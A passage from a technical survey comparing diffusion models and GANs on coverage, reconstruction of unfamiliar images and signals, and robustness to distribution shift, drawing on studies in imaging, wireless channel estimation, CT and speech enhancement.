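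Training on noised images also solves a sampling problem. If a network learned the score from clean data alone, mistakes in regions where clean data are rare would barely affect its loss. *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) explains that the network's estimates there would be inaccurate. Generation starts in such a region. Adding noise spreads out the training inputs, so the network trains on inputs far from any clean image, though only on training images with Gaussian noise.

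### Missing modes and wrong proportions

Song and colleagues proved a bound that explains why a diffusion model should not leave out whole kinds of data. The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. With g(t) for the strength of the noising at time t, and T for its end,

KL(data ‖ model) ≤ ½ ∫ g(t)² E‖true score − network's score‖² dt + KL(fully noised data ‖ pure noise)

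The last term is tiny in practice, so a network with a small score error at every noise level has a small KL divergence from data to model. The order of the two distributions matters. For the generator that makes only 8s, KL(data ‖ model) is infinite because the data contain 3s that the model never produces. KL(model ‖ data) is only log 10, or about 2.3, because every 8 the model makes is a plausible digit.

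The guarantee holds only if the loss is weighted by g(t)². Most developers use other weightings, including the plain squared error, because these give better-looking images. Song and colleagues found that the g(t)² weighting consistently improved likelihood but made FID slightly worse.

A model can also include every mode and still get the proportions wrong, as Salmona and colleagues saw with their 3s and 7s. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) recounts the history of this problem, known as score blindness. When clusters lie far apart, the score hardly depends on how much data each contains. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) explains that diffusion models often get the proportions right anyway because the missing information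 reappears at intermediate noise levels, where the clusters overlap.

In a small example, every clean value is −1 or +1 and the noised value is 0.5. At ᾱ = 0.9, the best noise estimate is −1.42 whether +1 makes up 50% or 80% of the data, so the network could learn the wrong proportion with almost no increase in loss. At ᾱ = 0.5, the best estimate is 0.10 when the proportion is 50% and −0.18 when it is 80%. This change of sign reverses the score, which points towards the middle at 50% and towards the larger cluster at 80%.

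For mixtures of Gaussians, Dennehy and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the denoising loss controls the error in the mixture proportions. They also found that a poor noise schedule can weaken this control and make some modes too large. Good proportions therefore depend partly on the noise schedule, which developers usually choose for image quality.

### Many gentle steps

Generating a sample in many steps eases the Lipschitz limit that one-pass generators face, because the steps' stretching factors multiply. Producing two bell curves 20 standard deviations apart requires a total stretching factor of at least about 5 × 10²¹, which 1,000 steps can reach by stretching only about 5% each.

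In Salmona and colleagues' test on two bell curves, the diffusion model's network had a much smaller Lipschitz constant than the GAN's generator, yet the model put fewer samples between the clusters than the GAN did. They suggest the diffusion model also succeeded because its sampler adds fresh noise at each step and because training optimises the score rather than directly optimising the steep overall map.

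The chain as a whole is still sensitive to small changes in the starting point, so some nearly identical starting points must end up in different clusters. Sampling in many steps makes it easier to learn to produce varied outputs, which is a different benefit from stability.

### How noise brings distributions together

The most direct argument about shift concerns the noising itself. Suppose a hospital trained a model on adult scans and now receives children's scans. If we pair each adult scan x with a child's scan y and add the same noise ε to both, we get √a x + √(1 − a) ε and √a y + √(1 − a) ε. Their difference is √a (x − y), because the noise cancels.

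The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance between paired samples, over all ways to pair them. Noising both samples in a pair with the same noise multiplies the distance between them by √a, so the noised distributions are at most √a times as far apart as the originals.

That contraction is modest, but the overlap increases greatly. Suppose two distributions are each concentrated near a point, and the points are one unit apart. Before noising they don't overlap, so one sample is enough to identify which distribution it came from, and the KL divergence is very large (infinite for exact points). After noising they are two Gaussians with variance 1 − a and centres √a apart, and the KL divergence is a / (2(1 − a)).

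| a | Wasserstein distance | KL divergence | Best possible accuracy at naming a sample's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 49.5 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 4.5 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 57% |

At high noise levels, a network trained on one distribution receives much the same inputs from the other. Adversarial purification relies on this effect to hide an attacker's changes. However, the noise removes useful differences as well as unwanted ones. If it makes a child's scan look like an adult's, it has removed some of what was specific to the child.

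The overlap in the table comes from the added noise alone, so an engineer could get the same overlap by adding noise to the input of a conditional GAN. A diffusion model also has a network trained to remove the noise at every level.

### The 2026 minimax theory

*Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* turns this contraction into a theory of worst-case error. A learner receives n samples from a reference distribution p₀ and estimates the scores of its noised versions. An adversary then replaces p₀ with any distribution q₀ within Wasserstein distance r. The risk is the estimate's average squared error on the shifted data, measured against the shifted score, for the worst q₀ the adversary could choose:

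risk = max over q₀ of E[ average over t from t₀ to T of ‖ŝ(xₜ, t) − ∇ log qₜ(xₜ)‖² ]

Here xₜ is drawn from qₜ, the noised version of q₀, and ŝ is the estimated score. The noising keeps a fraction a = e^(−t) of the signal's variance. The earliest time t₀ must be above zero, because without noise two very close distributions can have completely different scores. The main result also assumes that the reference data lie within a ball of fixed size.

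With d for the dimension of the data, τ₀ = e^(t₀) − 1 (close to t₀ when t₀ is small) and C a constant that depends on d and the size of the ball, the paper constructs an estimator with

risk ≤ C / ((n + 1)(T − t₀) τ₀^(d/2)) + 2r² / ((T − t₀) τ₀)

The first term is the error from learning p₀ from limited data, and it shrinks as n grows. If the reference data occupy a flat k-dimensional subspace, a modified estimator replaces d with k, which can make this term much smaller for images. The second term is the error due to the shift itself. It doesn't depend on n, so more data from the old distribution doesn't reduce it, and doubling the shift quadruples it. It also grows as t₀ falls, so it is largest for nearly clean data.

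A matching lower bound proves that the second term is unavoidable. For small t₀ and shifts up to √t₀, every estimator has a worst-case risk of at least a constant times r² / (t₀(T − t₀)). The constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of about 8,000, so the theory establishes how the error grows with the shift but is little help in predicting its size in a given application.

The same two sources of error apply to generation. If the sampler stops at noise level t₀, the KL divergence between its output and the shifted distribution at the same noise level is at most a statistical term plus r²/τ₀. With t₀ = 0.05, a shift of r = 0.1 adds at most 0.2, and a shift of r = 0.2 adds at most 0.8. There is again a matching lower bound, which applies to any method of estimating a distribution from n samples.

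A GAN is such a method, so the lower bound applies to it as well. The upper bound doesn't give diffusion an advantage either. If a GAN has learned p₀ perfectly and we add noise at level t₀ to its outputs, the contraction argument shows that their KL divergence from the shifted distribution is at most r²/(2τ₀), which is no more than the shift term in the diffusion bound. A bound on diffusion's error can't by itself show that GANs do worse. That would take a proof that GANs exceed the bound, or an experiment with both.

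The theory's estimator also differs from the diffusion models people use. It is an explicit formula that mixes the training points with a broad Gaussian to keep the estimated density from getting too close to zero. The paper proves that a neural network could represent this estimator closely, but not that ordinary training would find it. Its numerical test used four points in three dimensions and trained no network. In that test, the error fell with more data until the error from the shift dominated, as predicted.

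### Pulled towards the training data

Noise helps the inputs overlap, but the network removes it according to the training distribution. In the example where every clean value was −1 or +1, take an unfamiliar value of 0.4. Let a = 0.9, and suppose the noise happens to be zero, so the network's input is 0.38. An ideal denoiser estimates the clean value as 1.00, because 1 is by far the most likely source under the training distribution. This replaces the true value with a familiar one, which on a new kind of scan would be a hallucination.

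Sampling also creates a distribution shift. The network is trained on real images with noise added, but from the second sampling step on, its input is computed from its own earlier estimates. *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how this mismatch, called exposure bias, builds up. An error in the noise estimate, or in the numerical step that uses it, makes the next input differ slightly from those used in training. The network's estimate for that input is then slightly worse, so the following input differs more.

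Sources differ on how the number of sampling steps affects this. *SOAR* (2026) describes the gap as growing with more steps, while *Few-Step Diffusion Sampling Through Instance-Aware Discretizations* (2026) reports the most harm with few steps. Both can be true, because more steps give errors more chances to accumulate, while fewer steps make each jump larger and increase its numerical error.

In *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Yi and colleagues treat exposure bias as distribution shift and train the network on the worst inputs within a small distance of the correct ones. A one-pass GAN doesn't have exposure bias, because its latent codes come from the same distribution in training and in use.

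### Variety lost to guidance and distillation

The arguments for good coverage apply to a diffusion model that samples in many steps from the distribution it learned. Many image generators in use differ from such a model in two ways.

The first is classifier-free guidance, which makes images follow a prompt more closely. At each step the network estimates the noise with the prompt and without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

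ε̂ = ε̂(no prompt) + w · (ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt))

Setting the guidance scale w to 1 gives the ordinary estimate. Larger values push samples towards images that fit the prompt especially well, which tend to resemble each other. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) raised w from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that recall and the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct images in a set, both fell. In *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026), a formula for the coverage that remains under guidance had a correlation of 0.97 with measured Vendi scores over 320 combinations of image class and guidance scale. According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), strong guidance reduces overall variety when applied early in sampling and variety in fine detail when applied late.

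In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of coverage by drawing many images per prompt and keeping the best. Suppose one model always succeeds on half of the prompts and never on the rest, while another succeeds 40% of the time on every prompt. With one draw per prompt, the first model has the higher success rate, 50% to 40%. With eight draws, the first still succeeds on 50% of prompts, while the second succeeds on about 98%. A model that leads with one draw but falls behind with more has probably narrowed its range.

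Strong guidance produced this pattern in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On one benchmark, a guidance scale of 7 was best with a single draw, but as the number of draws grew, 3.5 soon overtook it and 1 eventually did too. Moderate guidance isn't always harmful, since in FLUX.1-dev, another image generator, 3.5 stayed ahead on the same benchmark however many images were drawn.

The second departure is distillation, which trains a student to imitate a slow teacher using only a few sampling steps. A popular version minimises KL(student ‖ teacher). This divergence is a finite 2.3 for a generator that produces only 8s, so the student can omit much of what the teacher produces. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the diversity of ten images for each of 100 prompts, as one minus the average similarity of the images' features.

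| Model | Teacher | Four-step student | Student with repaired first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.294 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.283 | 0.236 | 0.328 |

The students lost 20% and 17% of their teachers' variety. Changing the first step could undo most of that loss. When Tang and colleagues used the teacher for only the first of the student's four steps in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the score rose to 0.312.

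The repair in the last column is a lighter substitute that adds a small set of parameters, which act only in the first step. It also improved FID, but slightly lowered two measures of how much people would like the images. The repaired students score above their teachers, perhaps partly because the teachers ran with strong guidance, which reduces variety. *TWIST* (2026) instead changes only the starting noise, so that the student's images spread out more like the teacher's.

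Wang and colleagues compared five student models with their slower teachers on four benchmarks, using 256 images per prompt. Every student scored higher on the first image, but the teacher overtook it as more images were drawn in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Only LCM-SDXL stayed ahead on all four benchmarks. It is trained to produce consistent outputs along the teacher's denoising path, rather than to match the teacher's overall distribution.

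Those pairs differ in architecture and data as well as in training objective, so Wang and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They distilled FLUX.1-dev into the same four-step student with three losses. The student trained with an adversarial loss led the teacher up to 16 draws but fell behind at 32. The student trained with both an adversarial loss and distribution matching also started strongly and then fell behind. The third, trained to reproduce the teacher's average direction of movement over each step, stayed ahead of the teacher throughout and kept its variety. Automatic evaluators judged the images. The test included no GAN, so it can't show whether the students that lost variety still cover more than a GAN would. The results suggest that an adversarial loss can reduce variety even in a network that began as a diffusion model.

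## Which model reconstructs unfamiliar images and signals better?

Reconstruction tests a generator on unfamiliar data more directly than random sampling does, because the experimenter chooses the data and knows the right answer. The simplest test is inversion, which means finding a latent code that makes the generator reproduce a given image. In a harder test, the model must recover an image or signal from a noisy or incomplete measurement. Diffusion models have done better than GANs at both. However, the GANs also did poorly on data from their own training distributions, so distribution shift can't explain the whole gap.

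### Inverting unfamiliar images

In *Understanding the Generalization of Pretrained Diffusion Models on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), Ramachandran, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues inverted images with three GANs and three diffusion models. One GAN method, SPHInX, was the leading technique for inverting unfamiliar images and used a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, a collection of aligned face photographs. The other two GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL, were trained on ImageNet. To invert an image with either of these, the researchers started from a latent code and adjusted it 2,000 times by comparing the image it produced with the target. The three diffusion models, all trained on FFHQ, were a diffusion autoencoder (DAE), D2C, and a latent diffusion model (LDM) of the kind behind Stable Diffusion.

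The researchers decided what counted as out-of-distribution using the proxy A-distance, which is larger when a classifier can more easily tell two datasets apart. They set the threshold at a distance of 1.50 from FFHQ. CelebA, another set of aligned faces, scored 1.39, while the four test sets scored between 1.98 and 2.28. The usual formula for this distance can't exceed 2, so their scale must differ from the standard one. The threshold only describes distance from FFHQ, and ImageNet was familiar data for BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL.

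| PSNR in dB (training data) | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet sketches | dSprites (simple shapes) | QuickDraw (doodles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPHInX (faces) | 27.63 | 21.79 | 27.69 | 23.06 |
| StyleGAN-XL (ImageNet) | 26.83 | 20.85 | 24.87 | 22.68 |
| BigGAN (ImageNet) | 23.37 | 19.63 | 24.72 | 22.23 |
| DAE (faces) | 32.14 | 31.77 | 32.09 | 32.04 |
| D2C (faces) | 31.68 | 30.82 | 32.03 | 31.86 |
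| LDM (faces) | 31.84 | 30.96 | 31.67 | 32.01 |

Every diffusion model beat every GAN on every dataset. On ImageNet photographs, the DAE's squared error was a little over a third of SPHInX's and about an eighth of BigGAN's.

But BigGAN came last on ImageNet even though it was trained on it. StyleGAN-XL, also trained on ImageNet, did worse there than SPHInX, whose generator was trained only on faces. BigGAN even reconstructed the unfamiliar shapes of dSprites better than the photographs it was trained on. These GANs were evidently hard to invert whether or not the images were familiar.

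The sketches provide better evidence that distribution shift affects reconstruction. Between ImageNet photographs and sketches, StyleGAN-XL lost 6.0 dB and BigGAN lost 3.7 dB, while no diffusion model lost as much as 1 dB. The comparison is still uneven, because the photographs were already outside the diffusion models' training distribution. Sketches may also be harder to score well on, since a thin black line slightly out of place produces a large squared error.

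The models also differ in how much of an image their codes can hold. A GAN's latent code usually has a few hundred numbers. The DAE keeps a short code for the overall content plus a noise map with as many numbers as the image, which is 196,608 for a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels. D2C and the LDM encode and decode the image with a separately trained autoencoder, so their scores depend heavily on how well that autoencoder compresses images. A good reconstruction score alone doesn't show that a model can generate images, since the PNG format reproduces any photograph perfectly but can't generate one.

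A diffusion model can reconstruct something that it would almost never generate. The DAE finds an input's noise map by running a deterministic version of the sampler backwards. Suppose the training data are single numbers from a standard normal distribution. The noised data have the same distribution at every noise level, so the deterministic sampler leaves each number unchanged. The model therefore encodes an unfamiliar value of 4 as 4 and decodes it back to 4, a perfect reconstruction. It would almost never generate a value that large, because generation starts from random noise, which exceeds 4 only about three times in 100,000.

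Ramachandran and colleagues also tested generation. They inverted a few unfamiliar images, sampled new codes from the cluster these formed, and reported the best image quality so far on this few-shot task. The example images determine where the model samples, so this differs from generating such images without examples.

### The "prior holes" explanation

Ramachandran and colleagues attribute the gap to holes in the latent space of GANs. The prior is the distribution from which a generator draws its random codes, and inverting many images gives a second distribution of codes. A prior hole is a region that contains many codes from the prior but few from inverted images. An (ε, δ) hole has probability at least δ under the prior and at most ε under the inverted codes. For example, if a region contains 40% of random codes but only 1% of inverted codes, it is a (0.01, 0.4) hole.

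According to their lemma, such a hole can exist for any δ below 0.5 even when the two distributions are arbitrarily close in both Wasserstein distance and KL divergence. The Wasserstein part is sound, because one can cut the space into very thin slices and empty nearly every other slice into its neighbour while barely moving the codes. The KL part can't be right as stated. In the example above, the mismatch in that one region forces the KL divergence from inverted codes to prior to be at least 0.46, however well the distributions agree elsewhere. In any case, the lemma establishes that holes are possible, but not that they caused BigGAN's errors.

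The larger codes of diffusion models explain their better reconstructions more simply than the argument that noising turns any image into standard normal noise, so that the codes match the prior by construction. Complete random noising does produce such codes, but it erases the image because every image ends up with the same distribution of codes. Deterministic encoding keeps the image, but it produces normal codes only for data from the training distribution. In the one-number example, it gave the unfamiliar value a very unlikely code. Neither method therefore both preserves unfamiliar images and gives them normal codes, as the argument requires.

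### Searching a GAN and sampling with a score

Often the whole image isn't available, only a measurement y = Ax + noise. With a GAN as the prior, the search for a latent code then takes this form:

ẑ = argmin over z of ‖y − A G(z)‖² + λ‖z‖²,  and the estimate is x̂ = G(ẑ)

The penalty λ‖z‖² keeps the code z close to the codes seen in training. The search for z uses gradients computed through the generator, and the estimate is always something the GAN can produce.

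With a score-based model, the method adjusts the estimate x itself. It starts from random noise and repeats

x ← x + η s(x) + (η/σ²) Aᵀ(y − Ax) + √(2η) ζ

where s is the learned score, η a small step size, σ the standard deviation of the measurement noise and ζ fresh random noise. The score term moves x towards more probable signals, and the next term moves it towards agreement with the measurement. Because of the fresh noise, the procedure draws a sample from all the signals compatible with the data, weighted by their probability, instead of settling on one best guess. This is posterior sampling, since the posterior is the distribution that remains once the measurement has updated the prior. In practice the procedure runs through a series of noise levels, from high to low.

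The difference matters for unfamiliar signals. Suppose a GAN turns a single number z into the pair (z, z), and the true signal is (4, 0). Even if both values are measured perfectly, the closest output the search can find is (2, 2). The score-based method isn't limited to equal pairs, so an accurate measurement can bring its estimate to (4, 0).

### Wireless channels: train on one model, test on another

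Radio engineers have compared the two methods on this kind of problem. A base station with many antennas needs an estimate of the channel, the matrix that describes how the signal from each transmitting antenna reaches each receiving antenna. The transmitter sends pilots, which are symbols the receiver already has, and the receiver estimates the channel from what arrives. The channel changes when a user walks from a street into a building, so an estimator trained in one environment will soon be used in another.

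In *Score-Based Generative Models for Robust Channel Estimation*, Arvinte and Tamir (2021) trained a score-based model and a GAN on CDL-D, a standard simulation in which the antennas have a direct line of sight. They enlarged the GAN to have as many weights as the score-based model. On new CDL-D channels with antennas half a wavelength apart, the score-based model's squared error was at least 5 dB lower than the GAN's, meaning it was less than a third as large. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, the gap was more than 12 dB.

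They then tested on CDL-C channels, which have no line of sight, but left out the GAN. They explained that its generator could not produce such channels and that its error was too high to be usable, but they did not report the error. Their out-of-distribution gain of up to 3 dB is over Lasso, a compressed-sensing method that assumes the channel is sparse. The gain was that large only when the receiver did not know the noise level, and was 0.5 dB when it did.

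Arvinte and Tamir (2022) tested a GAN under distribution shift in *MIMO Channel Estimation using Score-Based Generative Models*. They trained on either CDL-B or CDL-C and tested on all four channel models from CDL-A to CDL-D, with 16 receiving and 64 transmitting antennas. The GAN was competitive when the signal was very weak, but it generally stopped improving once the signal-to-noise ratio passed −5 dB. The paper shows these results only as curves, so it gives no exact out-of-distribution figure for the GAN.

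| Score-based model compared with | Trained on → tested on | Advantage of the score-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GAN (2021) | CDL-D → CDL-D | At least 5 dB lower estimation error |
| GAN (2021) | CDL-D → CDL-C | No figure; GAN omitted as unusable |
| GAN (2022) | CDL-B or C → CDL-A to D | Curves only; GAN levels off above −5 dB |
| Lasso, compressed sensing (2021) | CDL-D → CDL-C | Up to 3 dB less signal energy for the same bit error rate |
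| L-DAMP, supervised network (2022) | CDL-C → CDL-D | 5 dB less signal energy |
| fsAD, compressed sensing (2022) | CDL-C → CDL-D | Up to 0.5 dB less signal energy |

The only exact figure comparing performance with the GAN is therefore for familiar channels. The 5 dB gain under distribution shift was measured against L-DAMP, a network trained to estimate channels from pilots. fsAD matched that gain without learning a distribution of channels. It assumes sparsity and uses the known shape of the antenna array, and these assumptions suit simulated channels better than real ones.

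The score-based model clearly failed on CDL-A after training on CDL-B. Its error reached a floor, where a stronger signal no longer helped. Two compressed-sensing methods beat the score-based model, the GAN and L-DAMP on this test. CDL-A mixes direct and scattered paths, and the CDL-B training data lacked some of them. A score-based model trained on all four simulations had no such floor.

In 2021, Arvinte and Tamir attributed the GAN's difficulties to its generator's limited range. In 2022, they blamed the optimiser for failing to find the best latent code. An optimiser that gets stuck would also hurt performance on familiar channels, and the GAN's performance did level off on those. The evidence favours score-based models over this GAN method for channel estimation, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from distribution shift.

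### The mismatch-to-noise bound

Arvinte and Tamir also derived a guarantee for posterior sampling with the wrong prior. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between the training channels and the real ones, and σ the standard deviation of the noise on the pilots. They define the mismatch-to-noise ratio as

δ² = W² / σ²

With enough pilots, the estimate lies within a constant multiple of σ of the true channel, except with a probability of order δ. For a simplified channel between single antennas, made up of several paths, they bound W by adding up the differences between the paths:

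W² ≤ Σ (gᵢ − gᵢ′)² + 2(aᵢ − aᵢ′)²

Here gᵢ is the typical strength of path i, aᵢ sets the scale of its delay, and primes mark the new environment. If one path's strength differs by 0.1 and everything else matches, W is at most 0.1. The guarantee is then informative when σ = 1, because δ is at most 0.1, but uninformative when σ = 0.1, because δ could be 1.

It may seem odd that more noise makes success likelier. The reason is that success means an error comparable to the noise, which is an easy target when the noise is large. On a quiet channel the same mismatch stands out, in line with the error floors on CDL-A at strong signals. (The proof relies on an earlier theorem in which the chance of failure scales with W²/σ². When W is smaller than σ, this is a stronger guarantee than the one the paper states.)

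The bound holds for any prior at distance W from the true distribution, including one learned by a GAN, as long as the algorithm samples from the posterior. The GAN method in these experiments instead searched for a single best code, so the bound doesn't cover it.

### When the measurement outweighs the prior

A small calculation shows how a good measurement can correct a bad prior. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution, the true value is 4, and the measurement happens to read exactly 4. If the noise has standard deviation s, the posterior mean is

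4 / (1 + s²)

The posterior mean is about 3.96 when s = 0.1, so the prior barely matters, but it drops to 2 when s = 1, halfway back to the centre of the training data. The posterior's standard deviation at s = 1 is 0.71, which puts the true value 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the method gives a wrong estimate and understates its uncertainty.

The correction works because a normal prior gives every value some probability. If the prior allows only −1 and +1, the estimate stays near 1 at both noise levels, and the error stays near 3. At s = 0.1, that error is 30 times the noise. The mismatch-to-noise bound has to cover priors like this one, so it guarantees little when the noise is small. A GAN that can produce only a narrow range of signals is limited in much the same way.

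Missing measurements are a different problem from noisy ones. Suppose a second pixel also has a true value of 4, but the scanner doesn't measure it. If the prior treats the pixels as independent, the estimate for the second pixel is 0, however precisely the scanner measures the first. If the prior has learned that neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9, the estimate rises to 0.9 × 3.96, or about 3.56. A prior trained on the wrong subject can therefore still be useful if it has learned how neighbouring pixels are correlated.

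Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, found something similar in real images. They used a diffusion model trained on bedrooms, cut down to three sampling steps, to recover a face from a noisy photograph with many pixels missing at random. Their algorithm searched for starting noise that the model would turn into an image matching the remaining pixels. The result first looked like a crude bedroom, but as the search went on, the straight edges faded and a recognisable, accurate face appeared. The bedroom model's statistics for neighbouring pixels were very similar to those of a model trained on faces.

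Engineers use the same kind of search with GANs, but the starting noise of a pixel-based diffusion model has as many numbers as the image. This fits the idea that small codes limit GANs on unfamiliar images more than the search does.

Jia and colleagues also proved a result about how quickly data can overrule a prior. They model the prior as M Gaussian bumps, each centred on one possible clean image, and treat two priors as different weightings of the same bumps. Suppose one image fits the measurements better than every other by at least δ₀ per measured value, on a scale based on squared error. Then the probability that the posterior picks a different image is at most

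C M exp(−δ₀ m)

where m is the number of measured values and C the largest ratio between two weights. With a million candidate images, C = 1,000 and δ₀ = 0.01, the bound is useless for 1,000 measured values, since it comes to about 45,000. For 10,000 values it is below 10⁻³⁴. The theorem assumes, however, that the bedroom prior gives faces a weight at most C times smaller than bedrooms. If a model rules faces out altogether, no amount of data helps.

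The method failed when filling in a solid missing block of an image and when enlarging a very small image, both of which the theory predicts will be difficult. In these cases, the measurements constrained the image too little, and the mismatched prior filled in inconsistent structure.

### Diffusion priors against simpler regularisers

The stability benchmark by Denker and colleagues, published in May 2026, is less favourable to diffusion. It has no GAN arm, and compares diffusion priors with learned regularisers. A regulariser R is a function, here a network trained on a denoising task, that gives implausible images a high value. Reconstruction then means minimising

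½‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

so the algorithm explicitly trades plausibility against agreement with the measurement. WCRR, the smaller regulariser, has about 10,000 parameters and LSR has 4 million. The diffusion models have about 80 million.

To create a distribution shift, the benchmark trained each method on CT scans of human organs, synthetic pictures of ellipses, or photographs of celebrities, then tested it on CT scans of walnuts. With 32 scanning angles, the PSNR in dB was as follows:

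| Method | Trained on walnuts | Organs | Ellipses | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCRR (small regulariser) | 29.07 | 28.27 | 27.44 | 26.47 |
| LSR (larger regulariser) | 31.86 | 26.61 | 25.17 | 29.37 |
| DPS (diffusion) | 25.75 | 19.38 | 23.86 | 24.01 |
| PnP-Flow (a close relative of diffusion) | 31.24 | 22.38 | 24.08 | 24.09 |

PnP-Flow was 2 dB better than WCRR when the training data matched the test data, but 2 to 6 dB worse when it didn't. WCRR never lost more than 2.6 dB from the mismatch. LSR lost up to 6.7 dB but still beat both generative methods in every column of the results table.

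Similar-looking training data did not always help. Organ scans come from the same type of machine as walnut scans, but they were the worst training set for both generative methods. DiffPIR, another diffusion method, reached 21.4 dB after training on organs and 27.6 dB after training on faces. With 128 angles, DiffPIR trained on faces was the only generative model to beat total variation, a classical technique that requires no training. It also had a better perceptual score than either regulariser trained on faces.

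Denker and colleagues suspect that model size is the cause, but their comparison changes both the type of method and the size, so it can't isolate the effect of size. The 2022 channel study varied size within one type of model and found a modest effect in the same direction. Among its narrowest networks trained on CDL-C, the one with six blocks of layers had a lower error than the one with four on familiar channels (−38.7 dB against −37.8 dB), but a higher error on unfamiliar CDL-D channels (−34.8 dB against −36.3 dB).

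The reconstruction algorithm matters too. As measurement noise approaches zero, an informative scan should produce an almost perfect image. With 128 angles, matching training data and no noise, LSR reached 45.8 dB and PnP-Flow 45.4 dB, but DPS reached only 27.1 dB. Its images never closely matched the measurements. A poor result from DPS under shift may therefore be due as much to the algorithm as to the prior. DMPlug, which searches for the starting noise much as Jia and colleagues did, stayed below 20 dB on walnuts even with matching training data, so the success of that approach on photographs evidently doesn't automatically extend to CT.

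### Hallucination and blur

The missing-pixel calculation also explains hallucination, since the estimate for an unmeasured area comes entirely from the prior. Denker and colleagues covered a large part of a cat's face in a photograph, then used models trained on pictures of celebrities to restore it. DiffPIR filled the area with a human face, while the learned regularisers filled it with a smooth blur.

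Anyone can see that both answers for the cat are wrong. An invented structure in a medical scan may be much harder to recognise than a blur, which is why Denker and colleagues consider blur the safer failure. Checking the reconstruction against the measurement may not reveal the invented structure either. DiffPIR hallucinated when reconstructing walnut images from 16 angles, yet the squared mismatch with the data was only 63% of what noise alone would produce.

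The advantage of regularisers was smaller on photographs than on CT. After training on celebrity faces, DiffPIR enlarged similar faces fourfold with a score 1.6 dB higher than WCRR's, but scored 0.6 dB lower on animals. Its animal pictures had the better perceptual score, however.

### Other benchmarks

Denker and colleagues cite Jia and colleagues as evidence that diffusion priors generalise strongly, and two other benchmarks as evidence against this. By their summary, INVERSEBENCH (2025) found that diffusion priors are strongly biased towards their training data and often miss unexpected features.

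The other, *DM4CT* (Shi, Pelt and Batenburg, 2026), tested ten diffusion methods on CT and reached a milder conclusion than the citation suggests. On simulated data, diffusion generally beat classical methods, including total variation. For medical scans from 20 angles with mild noise, the best diffusion method reached 27.9 dB, compared with 26.3 dB for the best total-variation method and 29.9 dB for SwinIR, a transformer trained specifically to improve poor reconstructions.

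On real rock scans, the diffusion methods' advantage over total variation almost vanished. With 60 projections, the best diffusion method scored 28.1 dB and total variation 27.9 dB, while SwinIR scored 32.4 dB. Shi and colleagues think limited training data and distribution shift probably explain the weaker results on real data, but they did not separate the two effects. They leave open the question of transfer between scanners and scanning protocols.

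Jiang, Gao and colleagues trained a diffusion model on knee MRI scans and used it to reconstruct brain scans without further training (*Robustness of Diffusion Model-Based Methods to Distribution Shifts in Medical Imaging*, a 2024 conference abstract). It outperformed total variation and a supervised U-Net trained on knee scans. However, it did worse than both on single-coil measurements with complex values, which record the signal's phase as well as its strength.

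## Which copes better with noisy inputs and noisy training data?

A prior trained only on clean images isn't exposed to noise until it is used. A conditional model trains on pairs, such as a noisy recording and its clean original, so the noise in those pairs affects what it can later remove. The best-controlled comparison of GANs and diffusion models trained this way comes from speech enhancement, the task of recovering a clean voice from a noisy recording. In *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement*, Shetu, Habets and Brendel (2026) trained the same network, NCSN++, with both GAN and diffusion objectives. NCSN++ is an existing architecture designed for diffusion, so using it shouldn't favour the GAN.

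### One network, two objectives

The GAN version cleans a recording in a single pass, while the diffusion version, called BBED, refines it over many steps. Shetu and colleagues also trained a copy by plain regression, which minimises the distance between the output and the clean recording without using a discriminator.

The two training sets each contained about 1,000 hours of speech mixed with noise. Signal-to-noise ratios ranged from −25 to 0 dB in the noisier set and from −5 to 30 dB in the quieter one. At 0 dB the speech and the noise have equal energy, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times as much as the speech. The test recordings ranged from −15 to 0 dB, so models trained on the noisier set were tested in matched conditions and models trained on the quieter set in mismatched ones.

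The mismatch is largest for the noisiest recordings. Those at −11 to −8 dB are noisier than any in the quieter training set, while those at −3 to 0 dB fall within its range, so they involve little shift.

The main score is SI-SDR, the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio. With s for the clean recording and ŝ for the model's output,

SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀( ‖αs‖² / ‖αs − ŝ‖² ),  where α = ŝ·s / ‖s‖²

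The factor α adjusts the volume of the clean recording to match the output, so the output's volume doesn't affect the score. The table shows how many decibels each model added to the noisy recording's score, first in matched and then in mismatched conditions. Among the diffusion models, GALDSE has the best SI-SDR in mismatched conditions.

| SI-SDR gain in dB, matched → mismatched | −11 to −8 dB | −7 to −4 dB | −3 to 0 dB |
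|---|---|---|---|
| NCSN++, GAN | 16.97 → 16.03 | 15.54 → 15.13 | 13.61 → 13.41 |
| NCSN++, diffusion (BBED) | 16.74 → 14.66 | 15.57 → 14.07 | 13.56 → 12.51 |
| NCSN++, regression | 15.99 → 14.94 | 14.49 → 14.02 | 12.49 → 12.06 |
| GALDSE (diffusion) | 16.75 → 15.22 | 15.51 → 14.58 | 13.54 → 13.54 |

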